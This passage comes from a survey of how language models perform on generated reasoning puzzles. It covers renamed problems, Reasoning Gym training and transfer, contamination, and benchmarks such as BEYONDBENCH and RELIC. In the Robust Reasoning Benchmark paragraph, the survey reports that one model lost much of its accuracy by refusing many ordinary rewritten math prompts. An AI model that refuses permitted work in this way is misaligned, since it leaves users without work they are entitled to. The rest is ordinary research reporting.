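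Strange spelling also makes problems harder for people. Khouja and colleagues randomly gave 172 people either an original or a disguised version of one of six easier problems, and those with the disguised version scored 5.7 points lower. Reasoning models lost about as much on the same problems, so part of the gap may not come from earlier exposure.

Renaming seems to reduce accuracy far more in a study of graphs, which are sets of numbered points with links between some of them. In *Detecting Differences Is Not Understanding Structure*, Thushalika, Kishanthan and Hevapathige (2026) asked three models whether two graphs were the same apart from their numbering. The models were right on 91.5 to 100 percent of 400 pairs of different graphs, depending on the model, prompt and format, but on 0 to 39 percent of 400 pairs made of a graph and its renumbered copy.

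A model that always answered "different" would score 100 percent on pairs of different graphs and 0 percent on renumbered copies, and some of these models came close to that. The study included no pairs of identical graphs with the same numbering, which would have shown whether renumbering or a preference for answering "different" caused the errors. The more detailed of the two prompts also told the models to reply with the answer alone. Without written steps, models fail even on products of two permutations, so these scores are weak evidence about renaming.

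Stronger models that can reason in writing lose much less accuracy. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, rewrote problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, in 13 ways, such as spelling every word backwards or writing the text in a zigzag across a grid. Nearly every prompt explained the rewriting rule. Average accuracy fell by 3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 8 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and up to 54 percent for open-weight models. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52 percent, mainly because it refused to answer many of the prompts. All the models did fairly well when the rewriting only substituted terms, the change closest to renaming a puzzle.

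*Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) found only a mild drop in performance after renaming the symbols in the rules of 35 games. Random strings lowered performance the least, and ordinary words whose usual meaning conflicted with the rules lowered it the most. In *Capture the Flags* (2026), a test on hacking exercises, renaming every identifier in the code had little effect.

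A tester can give a model each stack twice, once described as pancakes and once with random names. A large gap between the two scores suggests that the model's performance depends on familiar wording, although some of the gap may arise because the random names are harder to read, as StateBench's six formats showed. A small gap does not show whether the model learned the method in training.

### Training on the generators

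Developers can teach a model a method by training it on the generator itself. *REASONING GYM* exists for this purpose. Its more than 100 generators supply problems without limit, and their checking programs reward correct answers. Several of its tasks ask a model to rearrange objects:

| Task | Easy setting | Hard setting |
|---|---|---|
| Solve a Rubik's Cube | 3 × 3 × 3, scrambled with 3 to 10 moves | 5 × 5 × 5, scrambled with 25 to 50 moves |
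| Follow the colours of a cube as it turns | 1 to 3 rotations | 10 to 50 rotations |
| Rotate a square of numbers | Side 2 to 10, up to 10 turns | Side 25 to 50, 5 to 15 turns |
| Spell a word backwards | 3 to 10 letters | 5 to 20 letters |
| Sort numbers | 3 to 10 numbers | 50 to 100 numbers |

The hard Rubik's Cube setting changes both the cube's size and the scramble length. In the number square, four quarter turns cancel out, so 15 turns have the same effect as three. The number square's hard setting is difficult because the model has to copy 625 to 2,500 numbers into new places.

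On the hard settings, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 63.5 percent across the library, DeepSeek-R1 scored 59.5 percent, and Llama 4 Maverick, the best model without special training in reasoning, scored 41.5 percent. From the easy to the hard settings, o3-mini's score fell 25.6 points on algorithmic tasks, which include sorting and the number square, and 71.9 points on code tasks. The model also did badly on the hard Rubik's Cube. The library's designers suspect that models had learned solution templates instead of robust strategies. But the hard items are also much longer, and small errors at each step would lower scores in the same way.

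The designers then trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on one category of tasks at a time and tested it on others:

| Training tasks | Test tasks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | Algebra | 23.8% | 52.9% |
| Algorithmic | Geometry | 0.8% | 23.2% |
| Games | Algebra | 23.8% | 45.6% |
| Games | Cognition | 11.6% | 24.7% |
| Algebra | Games | 8.4% | 9.2% |
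| Logic | Games | 8.4% | 7.6% |

Within a category, training on some tasks raised scores on a held-out task by 2 to 12 points. The smallest gain, about one problem in each run of 50, was in cognition, the category that includes the turning cube. Across categories, algorithmic training helped a great deal with algebra and geometry, but neither algebra nor logic training helped much with games.

The designers also trained two small models on the library's mathematical tasks and tested them on established benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, both gained 0.5 points, which is within the margin of error. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Llama-3.2-3B gained 1.1 points and Qwen2.5-3B gained 9.7. The GSM8K prompts included eight solved examples and the MATH prompts had none, so part of Qwen's gain on MATH could come from learning how to set out an answer.

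Other researchers now train on these generators. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) selects 40 of them, including number sorting and the rotating square. A tester who uses the library in late 2026 therefore can't assume a model hasn't been trained on it. *DiscoGen* (2026), which generates machine-learning research tasks, comes with a benchmark drawn from the same generator and a request not to optimise for that benchmark, but a tester can't enforce the request.

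### What a score means after training

Once a model has trained on a generator, its score on new items shows that it can do the task at the sizes it trained on, but not how it would handle an unfamiliar problem or even a longer one. The small language model that learned the 2 × 2 × 2 cube, for example, solved only half as many five-turn scrambles as three-turn ones.

A tester can check further by changing the moves. There are about 8 × 10¹⁸ ways to choose three permutations of ten objects as the moves, and more than 2 × 10¹² if puzzles that differ only in the names of the places count as one. The tester can run the Schreier-Sims method on each choice to see which arrangements are reachable. The largest-first method does not work on most of these puzzles, but general methods such as meet-in-the-middle search still do. A model that can sort pancakes but fails on new moves at the same distance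 has probably learned only the pancake method.

The prompt in a product task already tells the solver to apply the moves in order. Training can still make each step more reliable, and the task measures that reliability. A shortcut can spoil the measurement, though. In one of Patil and colleagues' tasks, which asks for the sum of many copies of the same number, Claude 3.5 Haiku got every item right, even with 300 copies, because it multiplied instead. Llama 3 8B failed from 25 copies onwards.

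### How models respond to harder items

*BEYONDBENCH* tested 101 models, and scores fell sharply on its hardest tasks, which include sudoku and colouring the points of a graph. On these, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 56 percent, Qwen2.5-72B 34 percent and Llama-3.3-70B 27 percent. GPT-5 scored 17 points lower without tools and GPT-5-nano 48 points lower, so here too scores depend heavily on whether the model can run code.

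To avoid penalising a model for running out of space, Srivastava and colleagues shrink a problem until its estimated length fits within 85 percent of the model's output limit. Models with different limits may therefore face problems of different sizes, so their scores aren't always comparable.

Models can also fail by giving up early. *RELIC*, by Petty, Hu and colleagues, generates random grammars, which are lists of rules for building strings of symbols, and tests whether models can tell if a grammar can produce a given string. The grammars have up to 500 rules that combine symbols, and the strings have up to 50 symbols. Guessing scores 50 percent, and every model scored close to that on the largest grammars. The best of the eight models, OpenAI's o3, scored 70 percent overall.

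With the standard method, doubling the length of the string multiplies the work by eight. But in the tests Petty and colleagues ran in spring 2025, the models' reasoning was longest on short strings, at about a tenth of the allowed limit, and got shorter as the strings got longer. Where the researchers could read the reasoning, it shifted from applying the rules to guessing. In the November 2026 room-swap test, Claude Sonnet 5.5 used about nine times as much reasoning for 1,000 swaps as for 100, so it showed no sign of abandoning the computation.

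Petty and colleagues also trained two small Gemma models on part of their test and found no significant improvement. This appears to conflict with the gains from practice on MuSR and ZebraLogic. The results may differ because Gemma's training examples gave only "yes" or "no", while Olmo 3's included worked reasoning.

### Is it a narrow skill?

Sorting pancakes has little use in itself, so a critic can object that a high score measures a narrow skill. *REASONING GYM* acknowledges that generators can't easily cover areas that need broad knowledge or creativity.

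One reply is that scores on generated puzzles correlate with scores on other tests. Petty and colleagues found that models that handled longer strings in *RELIC* generally did better on two tests of knowledge and reasoning and two of following instructions. But they compared only eight models, ranging from one with a billion parameters to o3. More capable models tend to do better on almost everything, so some correlation would appear even if the puzzles had nothing special in common with the other tests.

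Gains from training are better evidence, but they are mixed. The gains in algebra and geometry from training on algorithmic tasks count against the objection, while the near-zero gains on GSM8K support it. Spiesberger and colleagues' results also support it, because practice on a benchmark mostly improved scores on that same benchmark.

None of these studies trained a model only on permutation puzzles and then tested it on something else. An experiment could train a model on long products of permutations and then measure how accurately it traces ordinary programs. According to the StateBench study, tracing some of these programs also requires getting almost every step right.
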